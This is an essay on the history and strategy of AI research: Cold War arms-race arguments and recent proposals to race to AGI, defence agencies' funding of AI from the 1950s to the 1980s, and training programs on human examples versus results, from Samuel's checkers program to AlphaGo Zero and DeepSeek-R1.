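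Even a very fast start gives only a temporary lead. Growth slows when a country begins to run short of matter and energy, and a slower country with similar resources can later reach the same limit. To benefit permanently, the leader has to use its advantage before the other catches up. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud estimated that a country that won the race to advanced nanotechnology would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors from arising. He doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

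He also thought it unlikely that any country would gain such a lead. Being a few years early would be extremely expensive, so a country that couldn't afford a "Manhattan Project" might not be far behind one that could. This probably applies to AI too, because followers can often learn from what worked without paying for the leader's failed experiments.

Gubrud still expected an arms race, because each country's fear that another might get far ahead would be reason enough to compete. Countries can therefore start racing over the claim about decisive advantage even if it is false.

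He used two ideas from Cold War strategy to describe the danger. An arms race is unstable when getting ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable when acting first brings one. Factories that copied themselves would make an arms race unstable because each generation of copies a side fell behind would matter. They would also make crises unstable by filling the oceans and space with opposing weapons at very close range. The side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other side's force before the other side responded.

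Gubrud concluded that countries would ultimately need an integrated international security system, whereas Good had wanted a single machine under United Nations control. Gubrud admitted that arms control and verification on this scale would require unprecedented cooperation, but he thought that relying on national strength was leading towards another world war.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 1997, Gubrud expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead a nanotechnology race, and China to be among the countries that would join them. By 2024, American advocates of a race to AGI were worried mainly about China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

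It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders, to what AI developers need. Suppliers would then have to fill these orders before others.

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part brings the definition close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, so a programme to acquire AGI in this sense would aim far beyond human level.

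*U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) quotes Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, as saying that the countries that first exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance" of power. This is a reasonable reading of history, but such a shift is much less than a decisive advantage.

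The original Manhattan Project doesn't support a stronger claim. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945, but its monopoly did not prevent its main rival, the Soviet Union, from testing one in 1949.

As evidence of Chinese ambition, the introduction to the commission's report lists AI, semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics among the sectors in which China seeks self-sufficiency and global dominance. This shows that AI is part of China's industrial policy, but a country could pursue that policy by using ordinary AI in its factories, without trying to surpass the sharpest human minds at anything.

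*An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024), an essay by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The description is fair if the evidence is about AI in general, because the commission's proposal depends on a claim about AGI.

All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report after six hearings with 59 expert witnesses, but only one hearing was about current and emerging technologies. The report makes 32 recommendations on subjects ranging from import duties to biotechnology, so the vote doesn't show how carefully each member considered a race to AGI. Martina and Tong noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies.

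The proposal fitted the political mood. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, reported a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and said the Trump administration and Congress intended to do little to regulate AI. A government that believes it is in a race has another reason to avoid rules that might slow its own companies.

Like Armer, the commission cited a rival's effort as a reason to move fast. But Armer was defending a small research field, whereas the commission wanted the government to acquire a finished capability from companies. In Armer's time, the best checkers program still lost to the best players, but by 2024 researchers were testing language models against physicians. This progress made it much more credible that somebody might build a machine with broad human ability. The claim that the first country to build one would keep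 a decisive lead had gained far less support.

### Deterrence and talks

The belief that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage can also be a reason not to race for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that a state with superintelligence might come to dominate the others, and argues that the others would try to prevent this. A state that saw a rival getting close could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, destroy its data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. By this reasoning, a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals into acting against it.

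Critics, including analysts at RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can retaliate after it is attacked, but a state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not a better training method. If spies take six months to discover a decisive project that takes only four, the sabotage comes too late.

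States could respond by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then sometimes attack projects that posed no danger. In Gubrud's terms, this would make a crisis less stable, because a country that expected sabotage would have a reason to strike first. The threat of sabotage is also less credible if a lead in AI is only temporary, since few governments would risk a war to delay a rival by a year.

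In the example of the race that nobody can control, each state would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. Talks can therefore help if they give each side reliable information about what the other is doing.

From 1973, American and Soviet researchers discussed cooperating on AI, including through an international laboratory. In September 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia. According to Kirtchik, more than 100 of the 220 foreign participants were American, and the conference's international committee included McCarthy, Minsky and the Soviet cybernetics leader Aksel Berg. In 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting American centres such as MIT, Stanford and IBM. Contacts slowed in the late 1970s, as the Soviet Union repressed its human rights movement and then invaded Afghanistan.

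The exchanges gave Soviet specialists a fairly accurate idea of where they were behind, which was more than Armer could learn about Soviet progress in 1959. But the exchanges were meetings of scientists who wanted to do more AI research, and weren't designed to limit it.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced talks on "super intelligence". These talks are between governments and concern machines beyond human level, whereas the American and Soviet researchers had been interested in uses of computers such as economic management. Both countries are still free to race. The talks would give either a reason to hold back only if they let each country check the other's most advanced projects. Such checking is harder than it was in 1964, when the CIA could follow much of Soviet AI research by reading journals, because companies now keep many of their best methods secret.

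## What defence agencies paid for

Armer wanted the United States to hurry because the Soviet Union was working on intelligent machines. But from the 1950s to the 1990s, the American defence agencies that paid for most AI research usually asked for machines that would do a particular military job, often faster than people could, with an officer still in command. None of their main programmes set out to build anything like Good's ultraintelligent machine.

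Researchers often wanted more than their sponsors asked for. An officer who needs a machine to find tanks in photographs and a scientist who wants to understand vision can agree on the same project. The scientist's goals are therefore poor evidence of what the officer wanted. Contracts, budgets and plans are better evidence, although officials also exaggerate when they ask Congress for money.

### The Navy and the Air Force in the 1950s

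The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the US Navy funded the university laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, his network of artificial neurons for recognising shapes. Navies have to recognise patterns, from radar echoes to the outlines of ships, so a practical interest in pattern recognition would be enough to explain the funding.

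The Air Force paid for research on how people think. It had supported the Logic Theorist through RAND, and the National Research Council reports that the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research funded most of Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology until the early 1960s. The two men worked in a business school that was bringing quantitative research on behaviour into management education. Newell later stressed that their AI work reflected the school's agenda of modelling how people make decisions and solve problems. The Air Force could use such knowledge to plan operations and supplies without wanting a machine that was smarter than its planners.

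The Air Force's air defence project, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), was much larger. It officially began in 1954 and went into operation in 1958. Computers at its direction centres combined radar reports into a single picture of the sky and coordinated the defences. The Air Force wanted speed and precision because people passing messages by telephone and teletype were too slow to keep up with an attack. SAGE could merge radar reports faster than any team of people, which made it superhuman at one narrow task. Its designers had hoped to automate nearly everything, but they had to bring in many operators for tasks the computers couldn't handle, and commanders still made the decisions.

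Defence agencies spent little on AI compared with projects like SAGE. According to Haigh, IBM earned more in the 1950s from custom military systems such as the SAGE hardware than from selling its new standard computers.

Defence money also went into machine translation. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, issued a damning report on the field's progress, and American funding all but ended. The sponsors acted like customers who weren't getting the translations they wanted. A sponsor that wanted machine intelligence for its own sake would have had a reason to continue, because the failures showed what the machines still lacked.

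### ARPA's computing office

ARPA's interest in computers began with command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. In June 1961, the Defense Department assigned ARPA to improve these systems. That November, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses warned ARPA that people commonly overrated what computers could do. They expected a commander's staff to keep doing most of the information processing, but still recommended basic research on perception, problem solving, learning and decision making, which gave ARPA a reason to support AI before anyone knew how a commander would use it.

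In 1962 ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office and made Licklider its first director, two years after he published his case for human-computer partnership. In 1964 he described AI as central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to advanced command and control. He also wrote that AI researchers were working on problems that happened to be basic to command and control, a much weaker claim than saying AI would soon run a command post. Four of the first nine organisations his office funded received money for AI.

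His successor, Ivan Sutherland, came closer to wanting machines that could work without people. Sutherland said that if AI researchers built a machine that could prove new theorems by itself, a laboratory in which mathematicians and computers worked together would be useless. He predicted that in the distant future, interest would shift from such partnerships to computers that sensed and acted on the world directly. But in the meantime, he gave priority to computer graphics, which helps people work with machines.

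The office's largest early commitment to MIT was Project MAC, which developed the time-sharing systems that Licklider wanted. One expansion of the initials was "Machine-Aided Cognition", which described Licklider's aim well. About a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget went to AI, with few specific objectives. The National Research Council found that researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their institutions' work during the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA funding as essentially free of immediate applications.

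ARPA made so few specific demands that it is hard to tell from its grants how capable it wanted machines to become. It in effect adopted the researchers' aim of matching people by paying for it, but a sponsor can support a broad field because it expects useful results, without caring whether the field reaches its final goal.

The results were modest at first. *Intelligent robots* (Maguire and Arnold, 1967) described a machine that Minsky was building with ARPA money. It had an electronic eye with 1,000 by 1,000 light-sensitive points, a computer and a mechanical arm with a two-finger grip. So far it could only stack identical blocks. Minsky next wanted it to build a house with an arched roof from blocks of different shapes, which would require it to work out whether each block fitted. McCarthy, who had a similar project at Stanford, told the reporters that the difficulty was getting computers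 to do such things at all, not how slowly they did them.

### Shakey

ARPA and the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center had a more recognisable military purpose when they funded Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), under a joint contract. The institute's AI centre, which Charles Rosen led from 1966, worked on "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", a description that fits a military scout.

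Rosen and his colleague Nils Nilsson put a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors on a motorised buggy, and planned to connect it to a computer by cable or radio. The robot's first task was to map a laboratory floor scattered with simple geometric shapes. They hoped it would later follow an instruction to carry a waste basket from one room to another. Rosen said their main purpose was to make machines that do intelligent things, not to replace humans.

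Even these tasks required research on planning, language and vision, because nobody had a good way to represent the real world in a computer. This broader scientific work suited the researchers, and some of their results lasted, including a planning program called STRIPS. But a sponsor waiting for a scout could reasonably be disappointed, and SRI came under heavy criticism when its funders began to expect more immediate results.

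### A talk from the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, so it has an obvious use for fast computers. One of its analysts, Howard Campaigne, gave a talk about intelligent machines to a military electronics conference on 16 September 1964. In *Time Is*, he argued that speed alone would not achieve much. His example was chess, which has 10¹²⁰ positions by the estimate he quoted. Even if only a millionth of them mattered, a computer that handled a million a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ years.

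He put more faith in better programs. Like Ashby, he pointed out that splitting a problem into parts shortens the search. If a problem has six unknowns with 40 possible values each, there are about four billion combinations to try. An intermediate goal that settles three of the unknowns first reduces that to 128,000.

Campaigne thought the greatest need was for an easier exchange of information between people and machines. He agreed with Mortimer Taube, a critic of thinking machines, that people and machines should complement each other. So far, his position is close to Licklider's.

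But he also thought that if somebody could build a thinking machine, "then it must be done; it is a matter of self-respect". He compared building one to climbing Everest and putting a man on the moon. He cited Good's idea of the last invention people would need to make, and saw no reason why a machine's learning should have a limit. The bibliography of his talk, which JF Ptak Science Books reproduced from the NSA's archives, lists a paper by Good on an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" dated May 1963, two years before Good published his famous argument.

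Somebody at the agency therefore knew about Good's machine and took the idea seriously, but that doesn't show that the agency aimed to build one. Campaigne was giving his own opinion, he told his audience that the "intelligence" in his subtitle didn't mean military information, and he didn't ask for a programme to build such a machine. He and his colleagues also didn't agree on what would count as one. Some would have been satisfied with a machine that outperformed some human being, while others insisted that it outperform everyone. Campaigne asked who would judge whether a machine had done that.

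### Conant's proposal at Los Alamos

Donald Conant went further in *Synergy and Artificial Intelligence* (1972), a report for Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. He proposed that people could build a high-level AI within a few decades and called for a major national effort. Once a program was advanced enough, he wanted its builders to teach it the theory behind its own design and let it examine all of its code except the parts that set its goals. It might then improve itself faster than people could improve it. He called this "a major goal", so his position was much closer to Good's than to Licklider's.

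Conant included "discovery of better defense systems for protection against enemy attack" among the long-term benefits of AI. The others were smaller and faster computer components, controlled nuclear fusion, and a better understanding of how to organise society. His nearer-term hopes included translation, searching the scientific literature, and robots for dangerous places. He didn't explain how an AI would discover a better defence.

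His case that machines would surpass people rested partly on a comparison with the brain. He wrote that a computer with a billionth of the brain's memory and processing speed could solve complex but narrow problems a million times faster than a person with a desk calculator. He multiplied a billion by a million and concluded that the computer was 10¹⁵ times better organised for such problems. The comparison is a poor guide to general intelligence, because engineers had designed the computer for those problems, while the brain also has to see, speak and control a body.

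He wrote under a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission, which was not part of the Defense Department. His report is good evidence that a researcher at a weapons laboratory could openly propose a self-improving machine. It does little to show that any sponsor wanted one, particularly since he thought most American scientists considered a highly intelligent machine too difficult for their generation to build.

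### The Mansfield Amendment

By the time Conant wrote, Congress had begun to restrict what defence agencies could support. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military dominated university science. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. According to Haigh, a 1973 law explicitly applied a similar restriction to ARPA, around the time it added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

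Congress wanted to reduce the military's influence over universities, but researchers who kept their military funding now had to make their work serve military purposes more directly. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, had also given AI its own formal programme. This made the AI budget easier for officials and Congress to examine, so managers had to justify projects by their immediate use.

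A speech project that Roberts started in 1971 shows the new style. He committed $3 million a year for five years and wanted a system that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended a target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. A program called HARPY came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems, some managers judged the project a failure, and the agency dropped the planned second stage. Project MAC could hardly have failed in this way because it set few targets for its AI researchers.

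In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical review of AI for the British government's research council. An American panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI.

Accounts of the cuts differ. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who remembered contracts of $2 million a year shrinking "to almost nothing". Moravec blamed researchers who had promised ARPA too much and felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal. But the National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, although demand for interim reports and tangible results grew.

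Haigh doubts that the whole field shrank. The main American association for AI researchers, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership reflects interest rather than funding, so Moravec may still have been right about some laboratories. The clearest change was in what researchers had to promise, which fits McCarthy's recollection that AI took on limited industrial goals only in the 1970s.

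### Strategic Computing

DARPA's most ambitious AI programme came in the 1980s. In 1981 the Defense Science Board, a panel of civilian advisers, ranked AI second among the technologies that might transform defence in the following decade. Japan then announced a $500 million computing project with AI software as one of its goals. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, praised the Japanese plan at a conference in Tokyo in 1981 and then, according to Garvey, toured American computer science departments warning of the threat it posed. The Japanese project helped researchers argue for their own funding, as Soviet efforts had before.

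DARPA announced Strategic Computing in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. It chose one application for each of three services:

- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would advise a pilot in flight.
- For the Army, a land vehicle that could drive itself.
- For the Navy, a battle management system to help commanders follow events and plan.

These applications followed an argument within DARPA, which Salisbury (2020) describes in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop a broad base of technology and let applications grow out of it, but Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted specific applications to drive the research. Congress would fund only concrete objectives and milestones, and the plan of October 1983 largely followed Cooper's approach.

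DARPA kept Kahn's hopes at the top of its plan. It drew the programme as a pyramid, with chips and faster computers at the bottom, then vision, speech, language and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and machine intelligence at the top. The planners wanted "generic" systems they could move from one application to another. Of all the major defence programmes, this came closest to pursuing general intelligence, but a system can be general without being better than people. A single vision program that could guide both a truck and a factory robot would have met the goal even if it saw less well than a human driver.

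Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, thought even this was too ambitious. A vision system built for driving did not work for manufacturing. He redirected the programme towards helping people operate military systems under time pressure, supporting commanders, and training personnel. The self-driving vehicle would have primary responsibility for its task, but the pilot's associate would only advise. Except for the vehicle, this division of labour was very close to what Licklider had recommended.

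The budget shows the same preference for applications. According to figures collected by the National Research Council, Strategic Computing added $435 million to federal AI funding from 1984 to 1988, rising from $49 million in the first year to $115 million in the last. The government classified all of it as applied research. In 1988 applied work made up 69% of federal AI funding with the programme included, and 46% without it. The council cautions that such categories are somewhat arbitrary, but it also reports that about 60% of the programme's money went to industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

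Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget at the end of 1985, and DARPA lost $47.5 million. A later plan moved machine intelligence from its own place in the pyramid into "software", and by 1990 the original AI goals had disappeared. Salisbury judges the record mixed at best. Nobody produced a generic expert system or vision system, though both fields progressed on narrow tasks. Speech recognition and language understanding did better, and moved into military and commercial use. The research gave the military some better equipment, but it would have been a failure for a sponsor that wanted a general machine, let alone superhuman AI.

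### Did military money shape the aims of AI?

Several historians think military purposes affected more than the choice of projects. Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* that under ARPA's influence, AI became part of an impossible attempt to enclose the United States in a protective bubble of high technology. He also thought the military's concern with command and control fundamentally shaped Licklider's vision of interactive computing. Yarden Katz thinks AI has consistently served militarism, American imperialism and capitalism, even as its methods changed. Johnnie Penn objects to the phrase "good old-fashioned AI" for early work with logic and symbols, because it makes that work seem apolitical.

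Edwards has a strong case about Licklider, who drew his ideas partly from his contact with SAGE, developed them in studies for the Air Force, and illustrated them with the needs of a battlefield commander.

Haigh replies that AI was not exceptional. Military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development funding in the 1950s, and computers were so expensive that researchers could find few other backers. He sees the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little of the vast Cold War funding to their own obsessions. He also quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT and wrote that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master".

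Military funding alone can't prove a special connection between AI and war, since the 80% figure shows that most federally funded fields had it. But the figure doesn't prove that the researchers were independent, because a sponsor that pays for most of a country's research may influence most of it.

Military money seems to have changed what the founders of AI worked on more than what they hoped to achieve. When McCarthy and his colleagues sent their 1955 proposal to a private foundation, ARPA did not yet exist, and they already wanted machines to simulate every feature of intelligence. McCarthy still wanted human-level AI long after the Mansfield Amendment.

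Sponsors also influenced the field by choosing whom to fund. ARPA gave most of its AI money to a few laboratories whose leaders already had broad aims, and those laboratories trained much of the next generation. Nine researchers gave invited papers at the main international AI conference in 1977, and six of the papers were by Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, former students of Simon, or a student of Feigenbaum. By backing these people, ARPA probably did more than any other institution to spread the aim of human-level AI, whether or not its officials shared that aim.

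## Training on human examples and training beyond them

An aim for AI can affect how a program learns only after someone turns it into a score that a computer can calculate. In imitation learning, the score measures how closely the program reproduces what people did in the same situation. Other methods score the result, such as whether the program won a game or its answer passed an automated check. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself and learns from the outcome.

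These scores conflict when the program finds a better move than the expert did. Imitation counts the move as an error, while scoring by results rewards it. Imitation therefore seems to suit researchers who want to match people, and scoring by results those who want to surpass them. But many of the most successful systems have combined the two, and neither method guarantees the intended level of ability.

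### Samuel's two ways of learning checkers

Samuel tried both methods on his checkers program. The program looked ahead through possible moves and replies, then gave each position it reached a score:

score = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

Each parameter, p, describes one feature of the board, and its coefficient, c, sets how much that feature counts. For example, the parameter GUARD was +1 if only the program had complete control of its back row, −1 if only the opponent did, and 0 otherwise. Suppose GUARD has a coefficient of 3 and each extra square the program can move to is worth 0.5. If the program has four extra squares but only the opponent has complete control of its own back row, the position scores 4 × 0.5 − 3 = −1.

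Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a checkers program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The program started with the rules, an incomplete list of parameters chosen by Samuel, and "a sense of direction", which came mainly from a fixed rule that it is good to be ahead in pieces. It then learned the coefficients for the parameters.

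In self-play, one copy of the program kept its coefficients fixed while the other adjusted its own. The learning copy scored the current position directly, then again by looking several moves ahead. Looking ahead usually gives a more reliable score, so the copy changed its coefficients to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. If the learning copy won, its opponent used the new coefficients in the next game.

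Samuel described training a program to imitate master play in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress* (1967). He put about 250,000 positions from master games on magnetic tape and had the program compare its preferred move with the one in the book. For each parameter, the program counted the alternative moves that scored lower on that parameter than the book move (L) and those that scored higher (H), then set the parameter's coefficient to (L − H)/(L + H). If 700 alternatives scored lower and 300 higher, the coefficient would be 0.4.

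The program could process 300 to 600 book moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play. It hardly needed to look ahead, and it didn't have to work out which features deserved credit for a win many moves later.

Samuel recognised that this method treated the book move as the only correct one, although another move might be just as good and the book might be wrong. He thought that with enough moves from books that were usually correct, the program should still approach the best evaluation its list of parameters allowed. This is an early version of the argument that a learner can average out its teachers' mistakes.

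A weighted sum can't represent a feature that matters only in combination with another. Samuel therefore developed an idea from Arnold Griffith, a student at MIT, and stored values for whole combinations of features in "signature tables". A table for five features with three possible values each has 3⁵ = 243 entries. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tables' agreement with the book levelled off at 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the weighted sum. Without looking ahead, the program rated the book move above all others in 38% of test positions.

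Neither method produced a master-level player. In 1965 the program, using coefficients from about 150,000 book moves, lost all four games it played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, and drew a hurried game with him in person. Samuel also became less hopeful about the signature tables after players below master level found basic weaknesses in the program's play.

The main obstacle was the list of parameters. Samuel was not a strong player, and the experts he consulted, some of them the best in the world, couldn't explain what they knew in terms he could use. Learning from self-play soon reached a plateau for the same reason. Scoring a program on results allows it to surpass its teachers, but only if it can represent what they have missed.

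In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player whom IBM presented as a champion. Nealey later won a six-game match against the program, with one win and five draws. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* blames Samuel's work for a false belief that checkers was "solved", which led researchers to neglect the game for over 25 years.

### Simulated evolution

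Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, who worked for the aerospace company General Dynamics, did not use human examples. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965), their paper, described programs that evolved to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Each program was a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of internal states and a table of rules that determine which symbol it produces and which state it enters next.

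The computer made a random change to a machine, such as adding a state or redirecting a rule. It ran the old and new versions over the symbols seen so far and kept the one that predicted them better. Fogel and colleagues also subtracted a small penalty from a machine's score for each state, because a machine with enough states could store the whole sequence.

In one test, the machines had to predict the output of an unknown machine that used four symbols and received random input. After 160 predictions, they were right 51.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common symbols. When they also received the input, their accuracy rose to 80%. An irrelevant input lowered accuracy to 40.5%, because the machines searched it for information it didn't contain.

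*Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, a set of lecture slides on the 1966 book of that name by Fogel, Owens and Walsh, describes an experiment in which machines evolved to predict a sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 elsewhere. Machines with very few states soon scored well, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. A machine that always answers 0 is right for 75 of the first 100 numbers and 832 of the first 1,000. The score therefore rewarded machines that had not learned what the experimenters wanted. When the experimenters gave more credit for correctly predicting a rare symbol, machines evolved that recognised multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime.

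Fogel and colleagues rejected the idea that machines had to copy human behaviour. Their definition of intelligence requires predicting one's environment and turning each prediction into a suitable response in light of some goal, and it doesn't mention people. According to the slides, humans appear very intelligent, but there is no reason to think they are the most intelligent creatures that could exist. In a test where people had to predict the next symbol after seeing ten, the evolving program consistently did better than they did.

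This was superhuman performance at a very narrow task, and it doesn't show that they planned to surpass people in general. The slides' remark that the program need not emulate people is partly an excuse for a disappointing result. It comes after an experiment in which the machines failed to group 16 signals as people would. The slides also credit Fogel with saying that copying people had held AI back for 30 years. He can't have said this in 1966, when the field was about ten years old.

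### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known comparison of training with and without human examples comes from Go. According to Aske Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020), Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and experts expected them to need at least another decade to reach the top. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's neural networks to predict millions of human expert moves, then improved them through self-play.

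In 2017, David Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo trained without human games, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It started from the rules and random moves. For any position, its network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The program used these to decide which continuations to explore, and this search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then brought the network's probabilities closer to the moves chosen by the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results.

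AlphaGo Zero still learned by imitation in one sense, but it imitated a stronger version of itself. As the network improved, the search found better moves for it to learn from, whereas a fixed collection of human games doesn't improve.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* gives the amount of training, and Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) gives the score of the match between the two programs.

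| | Earlier AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | Millions of expert moves | None |
| Games in training | 30 million | 4.9 million |
| Training time | Several months | 3 days |
| Games won in their match | 0 | 100 |

AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many games as it played in three days. After 40 days of training, it surpassed Master, a later version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

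The score of 100–0 reflects changes to the network and the search as well as the absence of human examples. Silver's team made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, so agreement with experts was no longer a good guide to playing strength.

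Silver told Agence France-Presse that the result showed algorithms matter much more than computing power or data. He was right about data, but Smithsonian Magazine understates the computing power involved when it contrasts AlphaGo Zero's 4 processing units with its predecessor's 48. Those were the units each program used to play matches, and generating millions of training games in three days took far more hardware.

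Axios quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that AI systems that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) can greatly outperform those that rely on human expertise. The evidence supports this for Go, where the rules are exact, a computer can simulate any game, and every finished game has a clear result.

### From human text to checkable answers

Large language models first learn by imitating human text. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token the writer used, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit and a probability of 1/16 gives 4 bits. If the writer made a mistake, the model receives a lower penalty for predicting the mistake than for predicting the truth.

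Developers then train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions and programs that have to pass tests. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The score doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer, so the model can learn methods that nobody has written down.

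If all 16 attempts fail, each one's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why human text is still so useful. Two programs playing random Go moves will eventually finish a game with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had results to learn from immediately, but a program that produced random tokens would almost never solve a difficult mathematics problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to repeating the AlphaGo Zero experiment with a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first being trained to imitate selected solutions. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, R1-Zero had presumably already learned from many solutions written by people, in its pretraining text.

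### Does imitation stop at human level?

A model can outdo each of the people it learned from by combining what they know. A person who has studied tax law probably can't also translate Finnish poetry and diagnose a rare skin disease. A model that imitated a specialist in each subject moderately well would have a wider range than any of them, even if each specialist was better in their own field.

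A model trained on human examples can also average out people's errors. Suppose 11 experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. A model that learned how often experts give each answer, and always chose the more common one, would beat every expert it learned from. If it chose answers in the same proportions as the experts did, it would be right only 70% of the time.

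Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in chess. In *Transcendence* (2024), they trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1000, a weak amateur level. When they made it strongly favour the moves it gave the highest probability, it played at about 1500. A similar model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players in the same way, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the games.

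However, averaging can't correct a mistake that most experts share, or find a good move that none of them plays. A rating of 1500 is also far below a master's. Averaging can remove errors that vary from person to person, but it helps less at the top of a field, where people make fewer such errors.

Yudkowsky gave a different argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two large prime numbers and writes the product followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it, which can be extremely difficult. He is right that perfect prediction would require abilities beyond those of any writer. But such passages are rare, so failing on them adds only a small penalty, and a model can learn easier patterns elsewhere.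 The training score therefore doesn't show that a real model will acquire such abilities.

Imitation is therefore not strictly limited to human level, but it rarely rewards a program for discovering something people don't know. For example, an AI system trained to predict the medical literature isn't rewarded for finding a better treatment than the one in that literature.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

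Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI should rely much less on human data. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, says the two want a shift towards systems that learn from their own interactions and observations.

David Silver and Richard Sutton's "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model. That data also lacks important discoveries that nobody has made yet. Experience does not run out in the same way, since a more capable system can try harder tasks and generate new data from them.

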